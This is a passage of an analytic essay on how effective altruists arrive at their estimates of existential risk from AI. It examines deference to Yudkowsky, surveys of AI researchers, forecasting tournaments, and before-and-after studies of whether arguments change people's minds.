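Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account. He concluded that people should read Yudkowsky's arguments but give his estimate no more weight than that of any other smart person who has thought about AI for a long time. Garfinkel said that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a full review would reflect better on Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky hadn't had time to check the post and wasn't asking anyone to defer to him.

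The alignment researcher Richard Ngo, one of the post's main critics, replied that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. Cautious people have cleaner records because they make fewer bold claims. He gave much more weight to the fact that effective altruists had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. But if they moved partly because they deferred to him, their agreement is weaker evidence that he deserved that deference.

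Ngo accepted that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but he would correct for that and still give weight to Yudkowsky's general outlook, because he thinks experts are most useful for showing us which ideas to take seriously. Rohin Shah, another researcher, replied that the exact number can matter enormously. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a plague that would end humanity makes a difference in only one future in 10,000. If the risk from AI is below 50%, preventing the plague keeps more than half its value. Ngo objected that one can't use Yudkowsky's probability of doom while ignoring his view of how little most work on AI would help. That is a fair point about choosing between causes, but an effective altruist asked for her credence in extinction still has to give a single number.

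Other critics disputed the examples. One thought Hanson had done worse than Yudkowsky in the 2008 debate, and that alignment researchers were far from agreeing that AI would improve gradually. Another compared the nanotechnology prediction to a bad school essay. Garfinkel rejected the comparison because few 20-year-olds decide a technology will soon kill everyone and then found an organisation to deal with it. The nanotechnology prediction also closely resembles the one Yudkowsky makes now.

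In later reflections on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel conceded that he had listed failures without showing how to weigh them against Yudkowsky's long experience, so he hadn't properly supported his conclusion about how much to defer. He still thought Yudkowsky's record suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He added that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't always the best judge of it, since they may be attached to it or may have believed it before there was good evidence.

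I think Garfinkel shows that Yudkowsky's confidence is a poor guide to how strong his arguments are. The record is much weaker evidence about whether the arguments are right. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, mentions the same nanotechnology prediction but notes that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right.

Giving Yudkowsky no special weight may also change less than Garfinkel's readers expect. Suppose an effective altruist averages the estimates of ten people, nine of whom say 5% while Yudkowsky says 99%. She gets 14.4%, nearly three times the other nine's estimate. In one of his examples, Ngo halves Yudkowsky's confidence and gives him 30% of the weight, which would give her about 18%. If she instead takes the median of the ten estimates, she gets 5% whatever Yudkowsky's estimate is.

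## Do effective altruists' estimates follow those of AI researchers?

Effective altruists who don't want to rely on a few well-known people can look to the thousands of researchers who build and study AI systems. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed these researchers four times by contacting people who had recently published at leading AI venues.

AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The questions hardly changed, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). In one of them, researchers assume that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5% in all three rounds. AI Impacts reported on a 2024 round in *Advanced AI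 according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

### Three versions of the extinction question

In 2023 researchers also gave a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions of this question. Each researcher saw only one, chosen at random.

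| Cause and time limit in the question | Answers, 2023 | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Width of middle half | Median and mean, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points | 19 points | 5%, 15.7% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points | 29 points | 10%, 20.5% |
| "Future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 19.9 points | Not asked |

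Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%.

All of these figures include outcomes other than extinction, although Grace and colleagues report them under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, Grace explains that she added disempowerment to cover scenarios that would effectively end humanity even if some people survived. She admits that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability. Some respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments, and in her experience AI researchers more often worry about something other than extinction.

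### Answers that shift with the wording

The researchers' median probability that AI would cause extinction or disempowerment was 5%, but their median for this happening through loss of control of AI systems, which is only one of the ways it could happen, was 10%. The researchers were randomly assigned a version of the question, so the difference can't be explained by different kinds of people seeing different versions. With this many answers, the three-point gap between the means is also unlikely to be chance, and the 2022 answers had a similar gap.

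Perhaps a named cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. That would also help explain why the specialists in Bensinger's survey gave higher estimates than those in the survey by Clarke's team.

The format of the question also affects the estimates. Nearly all the researchers in 2023 also answered a question with five possible outcomes, and their mean probability for "extremely bad" was only 9%. That should have been at least as high as their answers on extinction or disempowerment, because "extremely bad" also covers other terrible outcomes and the question assumes that very advanced AI exists. People may give the worst outcome a lower probability when they have to divide 100% among five.

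The researchers' forecasts of AI progress have the same weakness. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they didn't expect the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116. It's hard to see how machines could do every task that well for 69 years before they could do every job.

Grace and colleagues mention another study that found an even larger effect. College graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". A sceptic could conclude that AI researchers write "5%" when they mean "very unlikely".

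AI Impacts replies that someone who really means 0.0001%, and feels obliged to type a whole number, would type 0 or 1. And if 5% meant almost nothing, it's unclear what the many answers of 10% or 50% would mean. This is a good reply to the idea that researchers mistype their beliefs, but a weaker one to the idea that they have no settled belief, and that a researcher would sincerely say 5% today and 0.1% after thinking about lightning. Grace answers that people who have thought more about the subject give slightly higher numbers, though they may have thought more about it because it worried them.

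### Who replies, and how much they have thought

About 15% of the people AI Impacts could reach took its 2023 survey. Grace (2024) presented the results on the EA Forum in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, where a reader objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have given different answers if they had. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Mitchell, a researcher who ignored her invitation because she doesn't generally answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that people who do reply are more junior, or keener to have their voices heard.

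AI Impacts took several steps to limit this. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and it offered each respondent $50. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Some groups replied less often than others, but this didn't always inflate the estimates. For example, people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply, and those who did gave a higher median, 10%.

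The strongest reply to the objection that alarmed people were more likely to take the survey comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%, and people who have barely considered the subject are unlikely to have filled in a long survey to warn others about it.

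Only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest, and this group presumably includes the AI safety specialists in the sample. Even if everyone in the group gave higher answers than all other respondents, removing them would lower the median only to roughly the current 45th percentile, which AI Impacts reports is also 5%.

Unlike the median, the mean can be raised substantially by a small group with high estimates. If the most worried 10.3% gave an average of 50% on the version of the question about future AI advances, the mean for everyone else would be about 12%, compared with 16% overall. The median is therefore a better measure of what AI researchers in general believe.

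However, the defence against selection strengthens another objection, because if people who can hardly remember thinking about the question also say 5%, their answer may not be worth much. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American that he doubts most respondents are "performing a careful risk analysis". Those who had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9% on extinction or disempowerment. This may be because studying the danger raises people's estimates, or only because people who are already worried study it more.

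One comparison in the 2024 preprint makes the difference look much larger than this. In it, 71% of the people who had thought a lot gave an "extremely bad" outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But elsewhere the preprint gives the first group's median for that outcome as 5%. If 71% of the group gave more than 10%, the median would also be above 10%, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

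AI Impacts doesn't think the survey's forecasts are very reliable, but it says the answers show that some AI researchers worry about existential risk, which people used to deny. Still, 55% of respondents in 2023 said that concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.

### Money from effective altruists

Open Philanthropy funded the 2023 survey, and critics have suggested that AI Impacts might adjust its methods to get the results its funder wants. Grace replies that this kind of work attracts funding easily, so she has little reason to please anyone. She adds that much of the money, about $100,000, went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias, and that it would be strange to spend that much on reducing bias and then reintroduce it.

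The funder probably had little influence on the answers, since thousands of researchers chose their own numbers, but an influence on the questions is easier to see. The AI Impacts survey asks about extinction and permanent disempowerment together. Effective altruists count both as existential catastrophes, but many AI researchers might never have combined them. Grace and colleagues also thank Carlsmith, Cotra, MacAskill, Kokotajlo and Greenblatt for their help, so the survey isn't a fully independent check on those people's estimates.

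The two groups also overlap. Neel Nanda, who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, is among the survey respondents who agreed to be named.

### What researchers worry about most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026) analysed 4,260 survey responses from AI researchers, collected in the summer of 2024. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers into topics. They chose this question over asking for probabilities, which they argue treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how varied their concerns are.

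Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. The most common topic was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Because an answer could fall under up to three topics, the share that mentioned existential risk, alignment and control, or disempowerment is between 4% and about 8%.

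This result is compatible with a median estimate of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will end humanity, but is certain that it is already spreading misinformation online, might well name misinformation as her greatest worry. The London team would then count her among the 97% who didn't mention existential risk, so we can't conclude that all of them dismiss the danger.

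Both surveys also found that disinformation was among researchers' most common worries. In 2023, AI Impacts asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. When the London team let people choose from a list of harms, disinformation was among the top three.

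The teams have also disagreed about whose sample is better. O'Donovan and colleagues put their survey's response rate at 7.6%, while AI Impacts puts that survey's rate at 4%. O'Donovan's team sent 99,516 invitations. People started 7,595 surveys, which gives 7.6%, but the team analysed only 4,260, which gives 4.3%. AI Impacts' response rate for its own survey, 15%, counts everyone who entered any answer, so 7.6% is the fairer comparison. On either figure, AI Impacts had the higher response rate.

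O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of researchers who think AGI is inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who don't. About half of the sample thought AGI was inevitable. Some researchers may therefore give extinction a low probability because they doubt that anyone will build such systems, not because they think the systems would be safe. David Wallace gave a low probability because of such doubts when he reviewed Carlsmith's report.

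### Unfamiliar terms

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability someone gives to an AI catastrophe.) About 10% of the people he invited replied. Most respondents were academics, and roughly 9% were AI safety specialists, mostly from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that he belonged to.

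Field reports that 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Without the specialists, the figure would still be about 75%. But someone can agree that researchers should be concerned and still think a catastrophe is unlikely. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI "are generally overstated", so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements.

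Field also writes that only 21% of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea on which Carlsmith built his argument. This doesn't fit Field's results table, in which 63% had either never heard of the term or had only heard of it, so the other 37% must have known at least a little about it.

On either figure, most of these researchers didn't know the name of an idea central to effective altruists' case for worrying. An effective altruist could conclude that the researchers haven't considered the argument and decide not to follow their estimates. Field found that the least worried people knew the fewest terms from AI safety. He thinks gaps in knowledge explain some of the disagreement and that clearer teaching would help.

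But people can know the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term. In Field's survey, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, while fewer knew much about the term. The term is also most common among people who already work on AI safety, so knowing it may be a sign of belonging to that community rather than a cause of concern about AI.

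### A panel with deadlines

The most recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which has tracked the forecasts of AI experts, superforecasters and the public since 2025. Its experts include industry leaders and people who work on policy as well as AI researchers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

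In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median estimates for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

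| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A catastrophe on this scale could leave up to nine-tenths of humanity alive, so the probability of extinction may be much lower. But the question also excludes some outcomes that AI Impacts included, such as AI systems taking control without anyone dying, or humans dying out slowly over three centuries. LEAP's 10% therefore doesn't show that experts have become more worried since the AI researchers gave 5% in 2023.

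The LEAP answers show how much estimates of the risk depend on the pace of AI progress. Two experts who agree about how dangerous each scenario would be could still give very different overall estimates if one thinks rapid progress is likely and the other doesn't.

### Where the questions match

Nobody has published comparable estimates from AI researchers and from effective altruists in general. The closest estimate for ordinary effective altruists is from the EA Forum poll, which had a median of 15% for a catastrophe that could kill as little as a tenth of humanity. That is close to the 10% by 2100 that experts gave for LEAP's rapid scenario. The poll had only 12 respondents, so the difference means very little.

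For specialists and leaders, there are three rough matches.

| Outcome | Specialists and leaders: median, mean | AI researchers in 2023: median, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10%, 23% (Clarke's team, 2020) | 5%, 16% |
| Catastrophe because people can't control AI or it doesn't do what they intended | 30%, 40% (Bensinger, 2021) | 10%, 19% |
| Extinction or disempowerment within about a century | 25%, 34% (February 2026 summit, any cause) | 5%, 14% (AI only) |

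The specialists and leaders gave higher estimates in every row. The gap in the first row is modest, and the wording may explain some of it, because Clarke's team counted every kind of existential catastrophe. The gap is larger in the second row, but that row compares AI researchers with a sample in which MIRI staff were probably overrepresented.

The gap is widest in the third row. Some of it arises because the summit question wasn't limited to AI. In LEAP's rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. If people at the summit did the same, their median for AI alone would be about 17%, still more than three times the researchers' median. The summit also took place more than two years after the 2023 survey, and AI researchers may have become more worried in the meantime.

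Still, many AI researchers are as worried as the typical specialist of 2020, since more than 40% gave at least 10%. Estimates as high as the summit's median are much less common among them. The middle half of their answers to the hundred-year question spanned 19.9 points and started no higher than the median of 5%, so it ended below 25%. At most a quarter of the researchers, then, gave more than the summit's median.

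A selection effect alone could produce a gap of this size. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put almost the same question to people who had chosen to attend an evening discussion of the subject at Harvard. Before the event began, their mean estimate was 50.5%, three times that of the AI researchers and well above that of the summit. The comparison is rough, because they picked from ranges of probability and their question had an extra phrase, but it shows that a group of people who are neither experts nor leaders in effective altruism can give very high estimates.

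### Do effective altruists defer to AI researchers?

The gap shows that most specialists and leaders don't simply adopt the AI researchers' median of 5% as their own estimate. They may still defer in the looser sense of moving towards it. For example, a guest at the summit with an independent impression of 45% would answer 25% if she moved halfway towards the researchers' 5%. But someone who ignores AI researchers and finds the arguments only moderately convincing could also answer 25%.

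Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, AI researchers' median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, and the date by which they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved only from 2061 to 2060. Effective altruists gave AI a steadily higher priority over roughly the same period, so they can't have been responding to greater pessimism among AI researchers or to much earlier forecasts of advanced AI.

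More of the researchers did come to think that society should give AI safety research a higher priority, and by 2023, 70% thought so. Effective altruists may have been following that opinion, but they may also have influenced it, or both groups may have been reacting to the same advances in AI.

The EA Survey has the only direct question about deference to experts. In 2024, respondents rated how far they agreed that the community should "defer to mainstream experts on most topics, rather than embrace contrarian views". On average they were mildly sceptical, slightly more so than in 2022. Those who gave AI risk a higher priority were more likely to disagree.

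This is what we'd expect if the members most concerned about AI had set aside the views of AI researchers. But the question is about most topics, and members may make an exception for AI. A member could trust mainstream experts on vaccines and trade but not on AI, because she thinks AI researchers haven't studied the danger. Another could reject mainstream economics and still take her estimate of AI risk from the AI Impacts survey. Both members' answers would mislead us if we took them to be about AI.

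It's also unclear which experts members had in mind. Some may count Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both warned that AI could endanger civilisation, as mainstream experts. A member who agrees with them is deferring to two of the most eminent people in the field, although their views are more alarming than the typical researcher's. The question also asks what the community should do rather than what each member does. Someone who defers to experts in her own estimates might still want effective altruists to keep exploring unpopular ideas.

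Even the link with AI risk has more than one possible explanation. Independent-minded people may be more willing to take a strange-sounding danger seriously. Or people may first become worried about AI, then notice that most experts are calmer and trust them less as a result. Readers of LessWrong may have picked up both attitudes there. An effective altruist could also put AI first without rejecting the researchers' view, since even the researchers' median estimate of 5% may justify that priority.

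Clarke's survey of forum users is more specific because it covered AI, though only AI timelines. Respondents gave little weight to surveys of AI researchers, which fits the idea that the people most involved in these debates rely more on each other than on the wider field.

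## Do people change their estimates when they hear arguments or learn what others think?

A single survey can't show what would change people's minds, so researchers have to question the same people before and after they hear new arguments or learn other people's estimates. Suppose an effective altruist puts the chance of extinction from AI at 20%, mainly because people she admires say so. If she learns that other well-informed people say 1%, her estimate should fall. If it stays at 20%, she may have been relying on the arguments after all, she may distrust these other people, or she may have already taken their opinion into account.

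Nobody seems to have tested whether effective altruists in general change their estimates after hearing arguments or learning what others think. Researchers have collected estimates before and after in three other settings: a forecasting tournament, a long discussion between people worried about AI and sceptics, and a public talk.

| Setting | Who answered | Outcome | Median before | Median after |
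|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 6% | 3% |
| Same tournament | Superforecasters | The same | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Discussion, 2023 | 11 worried participants | Extinction or near-permanent collapse caused by AI by 2100 | 25% | 20% |
| Same discussion | 11 sceptics | The same | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Talk at Harvard, 2026 | 89 people in the audience | Extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | 50% | 70% |

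### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, and the rest in nuclear war, biological risks, climate change or long-run risks in general. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, describes the recruitment in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He and his colleagues wrote to universities, companies and think tanks, asked their contacts to spread the word, and chose from about 500 applicants. He calls the experts a "convenience sample" because they happened to be willing to spend four months on the project.

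Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Attending one meetup doesn't make someone an effective altruist, and the 42% covers experts in every field, so the share among the AI experts could be higher or lower.

Participants first gave their estimates in private. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and could revise their answers. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other. In the last stage, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again. In all, participants wrote about five million words explaining their answers.

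The organisers couldn't reward anyone in 2100 for being right about extinction, so for the long-run questions they paid people for correctly predicting what experts and superforecasters would say. They also set money aside to pay for accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030. Teammates voted on whose comments had been most useful, and the winners got cash prizes.

At the start of the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 6% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.5%. By the end, the medians had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. That is much closer to literal extinction than the outcomes in the AI Impacts surveys or at the 2026 summit. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the final medians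 were 12% for the experts and about 2% for the superforecasters.

The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6. It shrank less in relative terms, because the experts' estimate was twelve times the superforecasters' at the start and eight times at the end. The superforecasters' median fell slightly, even after months of hearing from people who were more worried.

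The experts' median did halve, which could be a sign of deference to the superforecasters, but Karger doesn't put much weight on the drop. AI safety was getting more attention at the time, and that alone may have reassured some experts. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts left first, the median would fall without anyone changing their mind. Karger thinks the people who left wouldn't have changed their estimates much if they had stayed, but he also says that those who did stay didn't change theirs much.

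### Why so few minds changed

Some participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. He found that many other superforecasters thought recent AI progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He had the most success with someone who couldn't see how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. He pointed them to a researcher's work on the subject, but suspected that other doubts of the same kind remained. Another participant recalled a dozen teammates, mostly anonymous, who often took more than a week to reply.

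Participants also disagreed about whose opinion counts as evidence. Karger recalls exchanges in which an expert said that a forecast came from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. A superforecaster would answer that this was just "one random philosopher's beliefs", and they would get no further. The expert was deferring to Ord, which the superforecaster refused to do. Another four months would not have changed either's mind unless one of them had found a reason to think differently about Ord.

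Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation for why participants' forecasts did not move closer together. Participants may have been looking for evidence that confirmed their views instead of carefully weighing each other's evidence, especially on questions about a future so distant that they would never be shown to be wrong. Participants who were very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

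Effective altruists made a similar mistake when AE Studio asked them to predict each other's priorities. People who defer to a group but overestimate how worried it is should lower their own estimates when they learn its actual view. The tournament gave participants this information in its later stages, but most of them kept roughly the same estimates.

Members of the public changed their estimates far more, and without hearing any arguments. When Karger's team showed people recruited online a list of unlikely events and their probabilities, including death by lightning, their median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 fell from 2% to one in 30 million. In a later version, the researchers removed the least likely events, and several people gave the lowest probability left on the list. These people probably had no firm estimate and meant only that extinction was very unlikely. Karger's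 team hadn't tried this on experts or superforecasters, who may have firmer views.

### One reader who did move

Scott Alexander, who hadn't taken part, wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he found the results awkward. He had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, while the experts put it at 3% and the superforecasters at about 0.4%. He had often argued that it can be reasonable to disagree with experts who have bad incentives or don't understand probability, but he couldn't see that either reason applied here.

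He lowered his estimate to 20–25%, joking that the relevant part of his brain would go on strike if he went any lower. If we treat the new figure as a weighted average of his old one and the experts' 3%, he gave theirs between a quarter and two-fifths of the weight.

The arguments seem to have had the opposite effect on him. He felt inclined to move towards the view of anonymous experts when he pictured them applying their expertise, but less so once he had read McCluskey's account of what the sceptics had said. He thought these were "the same dumb arguments" he had heard from other people. So the fall of roughly ten points came almost entirely from deference. He is only one person, and an unusually reflective one, but few people have published both figures along with the reason for the change.

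### Eight weeks with the other side

Alexander and others suspected that the participants had disagreed because they had never properly engaged with the arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with a smaller group of 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. The search for them began with suggestions from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

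The sceptics prepared by reading Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator present, and had to summarise that person's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, the researchers judged that each side could state the other's best arguments well.

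The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, left fewer than a million people or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Even this small change had little to do with the discussion. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of how policymakers and the public had responded to the recently released GPT-4. Only one cited something like an argument, about how often other species had died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting someone who corrected a typo.

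One worried participant lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because leading figures in AI had signed a public statement about the danger. The participant took the statement as a sign that people might slow the research down. News that experts are alarmed can therefore lower the estimate of someone who already shared their alarm but had doubted that anyone would act on it. Someone who deferred to the signatories would have become more worried, or at least no less worried.

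### What they disagreed about

Both groups expected AI to outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the worried group at 88%. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

The two groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance and the sceptics a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life much worse. The sceptics' 30% covers all three outcomes, not just extinction, and they may have been thinking mostly of the milder ones. Still, several of them objected to the label "sceptic", and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

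The sceptics also thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, since some people live in remote places. That explains only part of the gap. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median was still 1% among the sceptics and 32% in the other group.

These differences reflected more general ones. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived, and was more willing to trust a chain of reasoning without direct evidence for it. These attitudes apply to far more than AI, which may be why eight weeks of discussing AI didn't change them.

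The groups also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether an independent body would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of people, one from each side, the researchers expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points. A sceptic can't expect their estimate to change much in any case. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% averages out to 0.1%.

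Another strong crux for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds. The sceptics expected to become more worried if other sceptics did, and the worried group expected to become less worried if others in their group did. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that a change of mind among people whose reasoning you trust suggests they have learned something important, though they can't rule out that people simply want to agree with their friends. In either case, people seem to defer to others in their own group.

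So the fact that estimates didn't move in the two projects is weak evidence that people had formed them independently. A worried participant could put the risk at 25% entirely because other AI safety specialists do, and still ignore 11 sceptics because she doesn't rely on them. To test whether her estimate depended on the specialists she trusted, the researchers would have had to tell her that those specialists had lowered theirs to 2%.

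### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 the physicist Greg Kestin and Nate Soares of MIRI surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Kestin questioned him for about 35, raising objections gathered from colleagues and from people in AI safety. The audience asked questions at the end. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the same survey questions before and after.

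The 89 people chose their estimates from seven ranges, and the median rose by one range, from "40–60%" to "60–80%". Stating this as a rise from 50% to 70%, the midpoints of those ranges, makes the change look larger than it was. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one the second time and 6 gave a lower one.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also reports that people who knew more about the subject were not noticeably more worried beforehand, which is surprising if the arguments have a lasting effect. Perhaps earlier talks had raised the estimates of those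 who knew more and the effect had worn off, or perhaps the newcomers who came were unusually worried for newcomers. Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so the talk may also have changed how much people thought they had known.

The selection effect in this audience can't by itself explain the rise, because the same people answered both surveys. But because of it, we can't assume that people who would have stayed at home would show a similar rise. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who took the first survey would be a little over 4 points instead of 6.

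There was no control group, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from Soares's reasons and how much from his confidence or the setting. Kestin and Soares could have randomly assigned half of the audience to hear an equally fluent speaker who thinks AI will probably be safe, or a talk about something else. Some people may also have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to Soares, though the poll was anonymous.

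Soares was the speaker, co-wrote both the book and the study, and runs an organisation that exists to warn people about this danger. He had an interest in showing that his case persuades people, and readers can't know whether a survey showing a fall would have been published. That doesn't mean he distorted anything, and the paper reports the result among the experts, which didn't help his case, and lists most of these weaknesses.

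The 70% also rests on the question's assumption that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", so it is not a forecast of what will happen. Someone who answers 70%, but thinks there is an even chance that governments step in and cut the risk to 10%, has an overall estimate of 40%. A talk could raise her answer to this question while lowering her overall estimate if it convinced her both that unrestricted AI is deadly and that governments will restrict it.

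### Interviews with AI researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each and presented two arguments: that highly intelligent systems won't do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have reason to avoid being switched off. Gates waited several months before checking whether the researchers had changed their minds. Asking minutes after a talk is too soon to tell whether a change will last.

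*Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) reports that 24 of the 58 people who answered said the interview had changed their mind about something. That share, 41%, is too high because of which people Gates asked. Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of those who replied, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work.

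Researchers who found both arguments valid, or who expected AGI soon, were no more likely than others to report a lasting effect. The only good predictor of a lasting effect was whether they had said during the interview that they had changed their mind. None of the researchers who later did something new at work had said in the interview that they would be interested in alignment research.

Researchers who thought the arguments were valid tended to have more influential publications and to work at higher-ranked universities. Those who had already heard of AI safety were also slightly more likely to accept the arguments. Some may have been persuaded by what they had heard before, while others may have heard of AI safety because they were already open to the idea.

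Gates didn't ask for a probability of extinction, and "a lasting effect" could mean a new worry, less worry, or just a faint memory of an interesting conversation. Some researchers may have said yes to be polite to someone they had met. The researchers also saw months of AI news between the interview and the email, and Gates had no comparison group who had seen the same news without the interview.

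### Trust in the speaker or the force of the argument

The Gates interviews probably come closest to showing how much arguments can change people's views without much help from trust. Researchers who build AI systems have little reason to defer to an interviewer about how those systems behave, and Gates asked them whether each argument was valid. But those who accepted both arguments were no more likely than the others to report a lasting effect, so it is unclear what the arguments contributed. The interviews may have worked by showing researchers that serious people study the problem, in which case the researchers were again responding to testimony.

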